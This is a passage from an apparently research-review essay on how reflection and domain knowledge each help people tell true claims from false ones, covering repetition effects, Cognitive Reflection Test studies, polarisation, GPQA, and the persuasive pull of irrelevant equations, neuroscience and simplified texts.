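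In the fourth experiment, 89 students made their final judgments two days after the first ratings, and the pattern from the third experiment returned (p = .033 for the three-way interaction). For claims about known facts, repetition raised belief from 2.67 to 2.87 among students who had first rated how interesting the claims were, but had no significant effect among those who had first rated their truth. For claims about unknown facts, it raised belief in both groups. Briefly checking a claim can therefore keep repetition from making it more believable for at least two days, provided people know the fact that refutes it.

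Checking early may matter. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) report in *Judging fast and slow* that time pressure does not increase the effect of repetition. If so, a few more seconds at the final judgment may do little to reduce that effect. But someone who has already compared the claim with a fact may retrieve that fact more easily the next time.

### How much the accuracy focus changed

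In the third experiment, knowledge made far more difference than the accuracy focus. Students gave an average rating of 2.60 to falsehoods they could refute and 3.98 to those they could not, a gap of 1.38 points. Rating truth first lowered the average by only 0.25 points, from 3.48 to 3.23. Most of that reduction came from falsehoods that students could refute, where the average fell from 2.80 to 2.38. For the others it fell from 4.01 to 3.94, which is above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so students still leaned towards believing these falsehoods after considering whether they were true.

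The comparison probably exaggerates the role of knowledge, because the quiz came after the judgments and asked about the same facts. A student who believed that the leopard is the fastest land animal would rate that statement as true and then choose "leopard" in the quiz. The researchers would record this as a lack of knowledge leading to a bad judgment, although they had measured the same belief twice. Such cases were fairly rare, since students chose the wrong animal, author or president in only 8% of their answers and "don't know" in 48%. But a "don't know" answer also reflected the same gap in knowledge that had shaped the student's rating.

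The two figures also come from different kinds of comparison. Brashier and colleagues chose which students rated truth first but could not control what the students knew, and the falsehoods that students could refute may have been less plausible to begin with. The 0.25 points are the benefit of one extra check. Both groups had to consider truth in their final judgments, so the figure leaves out any reflection they did then.

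Because the analysis left out the true statements, the experiments also can't show whether the accuracy focus improved discernment. A person who became warier of all repeated statements would have believed fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths. General wariness can't explain why the benefit in the third experiment depended on knowledge, but it may explain some results when researchers use the method on other kinds of claim.

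### The same method with news headlines

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repeated the procedure with news headlines and also analysed the true ones. In their first experiment, with 172 people, repetition increased belief among those who had first rated the headlines for interest, but not among those who had first rated them for truth. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .085), and the researchers concluded that they had probably recruited too few people. In the second experiment, which had 403 participants and used only political headlines, the difference was significant (p < .001). The table gives the average ratings on a four-point scale of accuracy.

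| First rating | Headlines | True | False | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | New | 2.75 | 2.07 | 0.68 |
| Interest | Repeated | 2.90 | 2.28 | 0.62 |
| Truth | New | 2.72 | 2.17 | 0.55 |
| Truth | Repeated | 2.79 | 2.18 | 0.61 |

The last column is a simple measure of discernment. For repeated headlines, it was almost the same in both groups, at 0.62 after interest ratings and 0.61 after truth ratings. Rating truth first lowered people's belief in repeated falsehoods, but it lowered their belief in repeated truths by about the same amount, so they were no better at telling which headlines were true.

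Hardly anyone can check a report of a recent event against a memory of it, yet focusing on accuracy still reduced the effect of repetition. This seems to contradict the results for obscure trivia. Calvillo and Smelter point out that people may find it easier to judge headlines than trivia from what they know. Someone who follows politics, for example, has some idea of what a senator is likely to say. People may also have remembered their first verdict and stuck to it. The researchers used different scales for the two ratings to discourage this, but a person can remember doubting a headline without remembering a number. The study did not test what each person knew, so it can't separate these explanations. Under either one, considering whether an unfamiliar report is true may stop familiarity from making it more credible later, but people still need some basis for their first judgment.

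The second experiment also complicates Bago and colleagues' finding about politics. People with higher CRT scores favoured headlines that suited their side slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.12). They were more likely to believe true headlines that suited their side and to reject false ones that did not, which made their judgments more accurate. They may have known more about the news, and a correlation this small is weak evidence that reflective people distort the facts.

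### What reflection can do without the specific fact

Readers can often find reasons to doubt a claim without specialist knowledge. If a brochure for an encryption product promises a 128-bit key on one page and a 64-bit key on the next, any attentive reader can see that one of the pages is wrong. If it calls the product unbreakable because thousands of companies use it, the reader can notice that popularity is no reason to think so. If it claims that the product has never failed anywhere, experience with other products makes that implausible. A hurried reader could miss all three problems. On this view, the trivia experiments underestimate the value of reflection, because a bare statement about who wrote a novel contains no argument to examine, and general knowledge is of little help in judging it.

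*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) supports this view with a study of news in daily life. The researchers sent 110 students three news items a day for two weeks, shortly after a broadcaster published them. An AI model rewrote some of the items to include false information. Sometimes the students had only seven seconds to read an item, but they always had unlimited time to judge it. The reading limit raised their belief in false items by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and had no significant effect on their belief in true ones. In 77% of cases the students had not heard the news before, so they usually can't have been checking it against a report they remembered.

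The students did have background knowledge, however, and may have used it to spot a changed detail that made no sense. The limit also affected more than reflection, because it meant students had to judge the item from memory. Without the limit, the item stayed on the screen and they could reread it as they answered the questions.

People can also learn what to look for. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested briefings on strategies common in misinformation. The full briefing widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims. Brashier and colleagues found the opposite with repeated trivia, where help was greatest for people who knew the facts. But the planned comparisons with people who had not received the full briefing were not significant after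 the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so the larger gain on unfamiliar claims is only a promising sign.

This kind of reflection still relies on memory, but it uses knowledge that applies to many subjects, such as how misleading arguments work or what usually happens in the world. It works best when a falsehood is careless or exaggerated. The false claim about encryption keys is harder to catch this way because it is consistent, sounds modest and comes with an apparent reason. The true claim involves a factor of 18 billion billion, which sounds exaggerated, so a careful reader with no knowledge of encryption could easily reject it instead.

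## How much knowledge and reflection each explain

Giving people time to think can improve their judgments, but that alone doesn't show whether reflection or knowledge matters more. To compare the two, researchers measure both in the same people and test how strongly each is related to truth discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the few studies that allow a direct comparison, the two relationships are about equally strong. This result depends heavily on which claims people judge, however, and most of these studies tested knowledge of general science or familiarity with the media rather than knowledge of each claim's subject.

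### Reflection measured alone

Much more research has measured reflection but not knowledge. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw answers from 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. People were right 68% of the time. The researchers used signal detection to separate discernment from overall belief. The table gives some of their coefficients, and those for discernment add to or subtract from an average discernment of 1.19.

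| Characteristic | Truth discernment | Overall belief |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Greater age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (not reliable) | +0.10 |
| Familiarity with the headline | +0.16 (not reliable) | +1.03 |

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) had the largest coefficient for discernment of any personal characteristic in the analysis. But this can't show that reflection matters more than knowledge, because the analysis included no test of knowledge. Education is a poor substitute for one, since a music degree is little guide to what a person knows about vaccines. Recognising a headline is also different from knowing about its subject. In six of the experiments, people reported whether they recognised a headline, and they tended to believe the ones they recognised, whether true or false.

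Some of the CRT's coefficient may reflect knowledge. Sultan and colleagues note that nobody is sure what people with high scores do differently when they judge a headline. They may put in more effort or remember better cues, such as which outlets are reliable. The researchers also suggest that older people may have done well because of what they had learned over the years, but couldn't test this.

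The link between reflection and discernment also appears outside the United States. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues showed 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19 to each of 34,286 people in 16 countries. In every country, people with a more analytic thinking style were better at telling the true headlines from the false ones.

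The clearest exception is a study in Argentina, in which Perez Santangelo and Solovey asked 1,353 people to judge 30 remarks by politicians, half of them true. People who scored one standard deviation above average on the CRT had a d′ only 0.016 higher (95% interval −0.015 to 0.046). The researchers had decided in advance to call a link reliable if the probability that it was positive exceeded 95%, and it was 85%. People with higher CRT scores were slightly more sceptical of all the remarks. Political agreement mattered far more, as people were much more willing to believe remarks that suited their side.

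The Argentine participants saw the politician's name and photograph but no media outlet. Reflective people may be better at using an outlet's name as a cue, so leaving it out may have reduced their advantage. Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that displayed the source. But when Hubeny and colleagues showed 274 Americans 80 political headlines as plain text, also without a source, CRT scores still correlated with d′ at 0.30. The standard deviation of d′ in that sample was 0.49, so a CRT score one standard deviation higher went with a d′ about 0.15 higher (0.30 × 0.49). That is nine times the Argentine estimate and three times the top of its interval.

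This comparison is rough, because the Argentine analysis also adjusted for numeracy, age and education. Adjusting for numeracy removes the effect of arithmetic skill from a CRT score, but it can also remove some of the effect of reflection. Perez Santangelo and Solovey planned to use a six-question CRT but used the three-question version by mistake, so they had less information about each person. Hubeny and colleagues used seven questions, four of them without numbers. The Argentine volunteers were also unusual, with an average age of 58 and a firm preference for one of two rival coalitions.

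The main difference may have been the remarks. A voter who doesn't know last year's export figure has little to reflect on when a minister misstates it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Perez Santangelo and Solovey leave the question open.

### Knowledge and reflection in the same people

Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, measured science knowledge and reflection in 853 American adults on 12 March 2020. Participants saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. Some judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would share it. Everyone took a six-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and a quiz of 17 basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses and whether lasers work by focusing sound waves.

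The table covers the people who judged accuracy. Each coefficient is the change in belief, in standard deviations, that goes with a score one standard deviation higher. The last column shows the gain in discernment, which is the coefficient for true headlines minus the coefficient for false ones.

| Measure | False headlines | True headlines | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | −0.148 | 0.008 | 0.156 |
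| Science knowledge | −0.080 | 0.079 | 0.159 |

The gains are almost identical. People with high CRT scores believed fewer false headlines than other people did, and about as many true ones. People who knew more science also believed fewer false headlines, but they believed more true ones, so their overall level of belief hardly differed from other people's. One would expect this if reflection mostly gives people reasons for doubt, while a relevant fact can either confirm or refute a claim. The pattern held after adjusting for age, gender, education and ethnicity, with gains of 0.133 for the CRT and 0.147 for science knowledge.

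The researchers appear to have estimated the two relationships separately. If reflective people also know more science, each coefficient includes some of the other trait's effect. The quiz covered science in general, and someone can know how lasers work without knowing anything about coronaviruses. Scores on a test about viruses and epidemics might have correlated more strongly with discernment.

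A similar contrast appears in *Cognitive Drivers of Misinformation Belief and Sharing on Social Media* (Chan, Vaccari and Yamamoto, 2026), a study of social media posts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The study found that people with more news literacy, an understanding of how news works, rated true posts as more accurate and false posts as less accurate in all three places. Analytic thinking improved discernment only in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Presenting the research at a conference, Chan described the benefit of analytic thinking as lower belief in false posts, according to Bruns (2024), in *Drivers of Misinformation Belief and Sharing*.

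The lack of a link among Americans is surprising, given that the CRT was a strong predictor in 31 US experiments. But each person judged only five true and five false posts, so one lucky guess changes a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a real link.

Jones-Jang, Mortensen and Liu (2021) compared media, news, digital and information literacy in *Does Media Literacy Help Identification of Fake News?* Only information literacy, the ability to find and verify reliable information, helped people recognise fake news. This conflicts with Chan and colleagues' finding on news literacy, but researchers define and measure these literacies in many ways, so two questionnaires with the same name may have little in common.

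Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, used one regression to estimate the link between each of several measures and discernment among people who are alike on the other measures. Their 991 participants were representative of Hungarian adults who use the internet at least once a week. They rated 15 true and 15 false headlines, took a seven-question CRT and answered a questionnaire about digital literacy.

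| Measure | Correlation with discernment | Coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| CRT | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Digital literacy | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Education | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Opposition to the government | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On its own, the CRT had the highest correlation, though not by a significant margin. Its coefficient fell by almost half in the joint regression, because reflective people also tended to have other advantages. Education kept more of its link with discernment, unlike in the American results. The digital literacy questionnaire asked, for example, how often people rely on relatives to introduce them to new technology. Someone can be comfortable with computers and know nothing about the subject of a headline, so the 0.12 is not an estimate of what domain knowledge contributes.

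In *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, Dawson, Julku and colleagues (2024) tested longer texts, which give readers arguments and evidence to examine. They gave 174 people in Finland six real articles on whether the country should classify peat as a renewable resource. A score for cognitive skills, based on logical puzzles and probability questions, did not predict how people rated the articles' reliability. Participants gave their highest ratings to a poor article from an authoritative source.

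Dawson and colleagues describe subject knowledge as an important influence on people's decisions, but they measured it by asking people how familiar they were with the topic. People who felt more familiar with it gave less support to a petition to call peat renewable, a position the researchers considered unscientific. More than two thirds of participants supported the petition as much at the end of the task as at the start, so they probably brought their opinions with them. The study can't show whether people who knew more about peat were better at judging evidence about it.

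### Overlapping scores, short tests and missing experts

Even a joint regression can't fully separate reflection from knowledge. Suppose that reflection and knowledge each have a correlation of 0.30 with discernment and a correlation of 0.40 with each other. The regression coefficient for reflection is then:

β = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between reflection and discernment, r₂ is the correlation between knowledge and discernment, and r₁₂ is the correlation between reflection and knowledge. The result is (0.30 − 0.12)/0.84, or 0.21, for both reflection and knowledge.

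Knowledge and reflection each explain 9% of the differences in discernment on their own, which is the square of each measure's correlation with discernment. Together they explain 12.9% rather than 18%, because 5.1 points are shared. Each adds 3.9 points to what the other explains. The data don't show how to divide the shared part. One could credit it to reflection if people learned more because they are reflective, or to knowledge if learning taught them to reflect.

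In *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by "Survey Methods 101"*, a 2026 experiment, some people learned about survey methods and later assessed opinion polls of high or low quality. The lesson made educated people in particular more critical of low-quality polls. But when the researchers considered education, science literacy and other measures together, education no longer made a significant difference, mainly because science literacy accounted for it. If they had measured only education, they would have attributed the difference to it.

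A less visible problem is that short knowledge tests can make reflection seem to improve discernment when it doesn't. If discernment depends only on knowledge, with a correlation of 0.50, and reflection is related to discernment only through its correlation of 0.40 with knowledge, then reflection will have a correlation of 0.20 with discernment. With a perfect knowledge test, the coefficient for reflection in the joint regression would be zero. But if the test has a correlation of only 0.7 with what people really know about the subject, the coefficients are 0.32 for knowledge and 0.11 for reflection. Reflection gets a positive coefficient because CRT scores contain information about knowledge that the test missed.

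The CRT is also short, so the error can run in the other direction too. In the COVID-19 study, the questions within each test were about equally consistent with one another (0.69 for the CRT and 0.77 for the science quiz, where 1 is perfect). But this statistic doesn't measure whether a science quiz covers the facts someone needs to judge a headline about a virus.

How a survey scores answers also affects its measure of knowledge. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, warns that surveys in Singapore combined wrong answers with "do not know" responses. Someone who believes a myth then gets the same score as someone who has never heard of it, although the two might react very differently to a headline that repeats it.

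Another reason to expect low coefficients for domain knowledge is that most samples contain few experts. Suppose each extra correct answer on a 20-question cryptography test raises accuracy on encryption claims by 2 percentage points. If ordinary participants' scores have a standard deviation of 2 questions, an increase of one standard deviation in knowledge raises accuracy by 4 points. In a sample that includes many cryptographers, the standard deviation might be 5 questions, so an increase of one standard deviation would raise accuracy by 10 points. If the same increase in reflection raises accuracy by 6 points in both samples, reflection seems more important in the first and knowledge in the second, even though each extra correct answer has the same effect in both.

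### Why there is no single ratio

The choice of claims can change whether knowledge or reflection appears to matter more, even if researchers measure everything perfectly. Suppose that reflection raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, but only on claims that look implausible, and knowledge raises it by 30 points, but only on technical claims. On a list made up of these two kinds, reflection produces the larger average gain only if more than 60% of the claims are the implausible kind.

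| Implausible claims | Technical claims | Average gain from reflection | Average gain from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 40% | 12 points | 12 points |
| 20% | 80% | 4 points | 24 points |

A researcher using the first list would conclude that reflection matters almost three times as much as knowledge, while to one using the last list, knowledge would seem six times as important as reflection. Each ratio would be correct for its own list, but neither would apply to people in general.

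The Hungarian results show this kind of variation. Among government supporters, the correlation between CRT scores and discernment was 0.22 for non-political headlines and 0.08 to 0.10 for political ones. Among opposition voters, it was 0.31 for non-political headlines and 0.14 to 0.23 for political ones. One non-political headline said that telepathy exists and that anyone can develop it, which a reader can doubt without special knowledge. Partisan loyalty may also have weakened the link for political headlines, so plausibility is probably not the whole explanation. The review of research in Southeast Asia also found that the links with analytic thinking, education and health literacy varied by claim and setting.

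Most of the evidence comes from sets of headlines that may favour reflection. Researchers often take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream news, and Sultan and colleagues note that the two sets may differ in ways other than truth. Fact-checkers probably see many sensational stories and few subtle technical errors, such as errors about encryption, so the effect of reflection measured on these headlines is a poor guide to how much it helps with technical claims.

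How much knowledge and reflection explain also depends on what people are asked to do. In the COVID-19 study, a higher CRT score went with a gain in discernment of 0.156 when people judged accuracy, but only 0.043 when they decided what to share. For science knowledge, the gains were 0.159 and 0.071. Knowledge and reflection therefore mattered about equally for judging accuracy, while knowledge mattered more for sharing. People may share a headline because it is funny or alarming, without using what they know or thinking about whether it is true.

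A fixed ratio would also require the benefit of reflection to be the same whatever a person knew. Suppose people with neither advantage judge 50% of claims correctly. Reflection alone leaves them at 50%, knowledge alone takes them to 65%, and both together take them to 80%. Reflection then adds nothing for people without knowledge and 15 points for people with it, while knowledge adds 15 points for unreflective people and 30 for reflective ones. The 30-point improvement can't be divided into a share from reflection and a share from knowledge, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height. Brashier and colleagues' results for trivia are similar, since considering truth early removed the effect of repetition only for falsehoods that people had the knowledge to refute.

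Knowledge can also help people make better use of the context of a claim, such as who disputes it. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), people read disputed scientific claims. On average, they believed a claim less when the person disputing it was an expert in the field, and more when that person had a vested interest. Only people with greater scientific literacy were sensitive to these differences. A study that left out such cues would not detect this benefit of literacy.

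### Knowledge and polarisation

People with more knowledge sometimes disagree more. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a representative US survey to examine beliefs about six scientific subjects. People's beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with their politics and religion, and their beliefs about climate change varied with their politics. These differences were larger among people with more education and scientific knowledge. The survey showed little sign of this pattern for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which had not become political or religious issues.

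One explanation is that people use what they know to defend their side. People who know more may also have a better idea of what their side expects them to say. If so, a person could do well on a science quiz and still give a worse answer about evolution than someone who knows less.

The gap between liberals' and conservatives' beliefs can widen with knowledge even when knowledge makes both groups more accurate. Suppose that 50% of liberals and 40% of conservatives who know little science accept a well-established finding, compared with 90% and 45% of those who know a lot. The gap grows from 10 points to 45, but the more knowledgeable people in both groups are more likely to be right. Drummond and Fischhoff measured how beliefs differ between groups, not how well each person tells true claims from false ones.

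Sultan and colleagues found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test favoured headlines that suited their politics slightly more than others did. The coefficient for this difference was 0.16, and the researchers advise caution because it was so small. The same people were much better at telling true headlines from false ones.

However, knowledge doesn't move everyone in the same direction on every question. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* describes a US survey by Kahan and colleagues in which people who knew more science were, on the whole, slightly less concerned about climate change. Their concern also depended more on their general view of society than did the concern of people who knew less. The survey shows that knowing more science need not lead people to agree with scientists' warnings, though it doesn't show that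 they had the facts wrong, because concern is partly a matter of values.

Critics of the idea that people use knowledge to defend their side argue that informed people may disagree because they started with different beliefs and heard different evidence. Suppose two people are undecided about a claim. One reads an outlet that supports it and the other reads an outlet that disputes it. Both double the odds they give to their outlet's position with each article they read. After one article, the first person is 67% sure of the claim and the second is 33% sure. After four, their odds are 16 to 1 in opposite directions, or 94% and 6%. Reading more has pushed them apart. At least one of them has trusted a misleading source, but both have used the same rule and neither has tried to protect a favourite belief.

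Research on COVID-19 gives this reply some support. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (2022), Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues report surveys from March and December 2020 of 1,339 Americans, 1,283 Britons and 644 Canadians. In the United States, skilled thinkers were more politically divided than others in December but not in March. Yet skilled thinkers in every country and on both sides of politics held fewer misconceptions about the virus. American sceptics tended to distrust mainstream news and trust conservative outlets, which suggests that different sources of information drove the division. But the surveys can't rule out that people chose outlets to suit what they already believed.

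Hubeny and colleagues tested both explanations by measuring personality traits. If people distort the truth to protect their self-image, those with low self-esteem might show more bias towards their own side. If the bias comes from strong existing beliefs, overconfident people might show more of it. Neither pattern appeared reliably across their two studies. But personality questionnaires only indirectly measure how strongly someone holds a particular belief, so this is only weak evidence against either explanation.

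A more direct method is to show people new evidence and record how their views change. In *Contested science*, only 11.9% of participants became more extreme in the direction they already leaned on climate change, and 8.8% did on nanotechnology. Even these people weren't necessarily biased, since anyone who finds that the evidence supports their view has a reason to become more confident.

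## Judging a technical claim without the knowledge

Almost everyone knows something about the subjects in the news, so studies of headlines rarely show how well people judge a claim by reasoning alone. Advanced science questions come closer to showing this. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other subjects scored 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

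If people either know an answer or guess at random, and k is the share of answers they know, their score is k + (1 − k)/4. That makes k about 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the specialists. The outsiders could also have scored about 33% by ruling out one wrong option on every question and guessing among the other three. They scored only a little above chance despite long and careful work. The specialists also made many errors, and their score rises only to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised.

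The 31-point gap doesn't apply to technical claims in general, because Rein and Bowman wanted extremely difficult questions that a web search couldn't answer. Filtering can also exaggerate a gap like this. Suppose the makers of a test try it on outsiders, discard the questions that too many of them get right, and report the same outsiders' scores on the rest. Some of the discarded answers were lucky guesses, so the outsiders look worse than they are. The table shows how large this error is if three outsiders try each question and all the questions are equally hard.

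| Outsiders' real accuracy | Score after discarding questions that all three got right | Score after discarding questions that two or three got right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 24% | 17% |
| 40% | 36% | 22% |

The stricter rule would almost halve a real accuracy of 40%. But the average under that rule could not exceed 33%, because at most one person in three got each remaining question right. The outsiders' 34% is therefore more consistent with a mild filter or none, and a mild filter would account for only a few points of the gap.

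The strongest AI system in the original tests, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. Leading models have since scored higher than the specialists, so an AI system can often answer questions like these more accurately than the person it advises. Rein and Bowman intended the questions for experiments on how people could get truthful answers from such systems.

### How technical language impresses readers

People who can't check a claim still form an opinion of it, and technical language can influence that opinion even when it means nothing. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to judge research from two abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random for each participant. The sentence came from an unrelated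 paper on reaction times and presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects".

Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The table gives the average advantage of the abstract with the equation. The 95% intervals follow from the averages and standard deviations Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
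| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The equation impressed people from the humanities, the social sciences and education, but not those from mathematics, science and technology. The medical group was too small to show whether doctors resemble scientists in this respect. General experience of research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

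Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training find it hard to criticise an equation, though he didn't test their mathematics, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But readers didn't need mathematics to see that something was wrong, because neither abstract mentioned sequential effects outside the sentence containing the equation, or anything the symbols could stand for. Some readers probably assumed that the equation made sense to somebody and that they were at fault for not understanding it.

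Neuroscience can have a similar effect on explanations of how people think. Deena Weisberg and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 with short descriptions of psychological findings. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) describes how each finding came with a good or a bad explanation, which either mentioned neuroscience or did not.

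One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular. The version with neuroscience added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain the mistake either.

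The 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The irrelevant neuroscience made novices and students more satisfied with the bad explanations. It did not have this effect on the experts, who were less satisfied with good explanations that contained it.

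Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed a flaw in the original wording. The neuroscience broke up the circular sentence, which may have made the circularity harder to see, and it also made the explanation longer. In four new experiments with 385 students, the researchers put the irrelevant neuroscience at the end of the explanation. In the last three, they also compared it with irrelevant sentences from other fields. The table shows how much neuroscience raised ratings on a seven-point scale. The last column shows how much higher students rated a good explanation than a circular one.

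| Experiment | Neuroscience compared with no addition | Compared with social science | Compared with other natural sciences and mathematics | Good compared with circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | | | +0.70 |
| 2 | +0.48 | +0.31 | | +0.80 |
| 3 | | +0.53 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| 4 | | +0.29 | +0.36 | +0.54 |

In the first experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised students' ratings of an explanation slightly more than adding explanatory content did. Sentences about genes or physics raised ratings less, although students also admired those sciences. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think that people see the brain as the natural cause of anything mental, so a sentence about it seems relevant.

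The students also took the CRT and judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. In three of the four experiments, students who did well on at least one of these measures were better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But students with better analytic skills were swayed by the neuroscience almost as much as the others. Only one of the 21 correlations was significant, at −0.24, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

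This difference makes sense if only one of the two tasks requires some knowledge of neuroscience. A careful reader can see that an explanation is circular by comparing it with the finding it is meant to explain. But the reader needs some idea of what a good neuroscientific explanation would look like to see that activity in the frontal lobes adds nothing. A little teaching may not be enough, since students on a physiological psychology course were as susceptible as those on an introductory one.

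Later experiments have not supported every result in this field. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that brain images made the reasoning in science articles seem better. Michael (2013) combined their data with ten new experiments and found that a brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article's conclusions. In Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first experiment, a brain image also added nothing to the effect of the text.

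The effect of text has held up better, though it is modest and varies with the material. Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. Their own results, from 887 biology and biochemistry students tested between 2008 and 2022, were mixed. Each student rated one explanation of why people overestimate what others know. Adding neuroscience hardly changed the ratings of the circular explanation, and it lowered the average rating of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

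Väth and colleagues then tested 430 people online with all 18 findings from the original study. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations mostly among people with less expertise (p < .001). Specialist knowledge seems to have made experts less impressed by their field's vocabulary, but the scale of expertise ran from people without a high school diploma to lecturers and professors of neuroscience, so the result may partly reflect general education. The experts were not reliably better than other people at telling good explanations from circular ones. Across all participants, good explanations scored only 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3.

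### Texts that are easy to understand

Replacing the jargon with plain words creates a different problem. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster examined it in *When science becomes too easy*, which looks at how popular science articles affect laypeople's confidence. Fradera, a writer on psychology, reports that the study had 73 German participants with a range of educational backgrounds. They read some articles written for the public and others written for experts.

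People trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to consult someone who knew more after reading the popular articles, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The researchers suggest that a simplified account can make readers think they already have a fairly complete picture. They call this the easiness effect. An earlier paper, *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), also examined how the way a text presents science affects how much laypeople rely on their own judgment.

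The easiness effect resembles fluency, but it concerns readers' confidence in their own verdict as well as their belief in the claim. Readers who find a text hard at least have a warning that the subject may be beyond them, and an easy text removes that warning without supplying the missing knowledge. Clear writing still helps, since people can't evaluate an argument they don't understand. But understanding what an argument means feels much like being able to tell whether it is right.

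Both difficult and easy texts can therefore mislead readers. In Eriksson's experiment, people rated research more highly because it included a sentence they couldn't understand, while Scharrer's participants trusted their own judgment more because they understood the text. A persuader could probably exploit both tendencies by adding a few technical terms to a simple explanation, although these studies did not test that combination.

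### What a reader can and can't check

A reader without specialist knowledge can still spot contradictions and irrelevant reasons, like those in the encryption brochure, although the neuroscience experiments show that unfamiliar terms make irrelevance harder to see. The reader can also check validity, meaning whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. But the reader can't tell whether an unfamiliar premise is true, or whether the argument leaves out a fact that would change the conclusion.

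Suppose someone wants to know whether they can eat soup that stood in a warm kitchen overnight. An adviser offers this argument about *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of food poisoning:

1. *Staphylococcus aureus* causes food poisoning only through a toxin that it releases into food.
2. Boiling soup for ten minutes kills all the *Staphylococcus aureus* in it.
3. Boiling soup for ten minutes also destroys all the toxin.
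4. Therefore, soup that has boiled for ten minutes can't cause *Staphylococcus aureus* food poisoning if people eat it immediately.

The argument is valid, because if the toxin is gone and no bacteria are left to make more, nothing remains that could cause this kind of poisoning. The premises are consistent, and the conclusion depends on each of them. But premise 3 is false, because the toxin withstands boiling. A microbiologist would quickly spot the error. A reader without that knowledge could study the argument carefully and find nothing wrong with it, and might even find premise 3 more plausible than premise 1, which is true.

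Suppose a second adviser replaces premise 3 with the true statement that the toxin survives boiling, and concludes that the soup may still be dangerous. This argument is valid too. The reader can use logic to work out that the two advisers can't both be right and that they disagree about what heat does to the toxin. This usefully shows the reader which fact to look up, but the reader can't work out by logic alone whether the toxin survives boiling.

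Omissions are harder to notice. The first adviser could have said only that *Staphylococcus aureus* causes food poisoning and that boiling kills it, so boiling makes the soup safe. Both premises are true. Strictly, the argument is invalid, because it depends on an unstated premise, that dead bacteria leave nothing harmful behind. Most people would not think of a toxin that nobody had mentioned. A very careful reader might spot the missing premise, but would still need to know microbiology to tell that it is false.

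Simple arithmetic shows how little a valid argument can do for someone who doubts its premises. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. For an argument with three premises, this gives:

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + P(premise 2 is false) + P(premise 3 is false)

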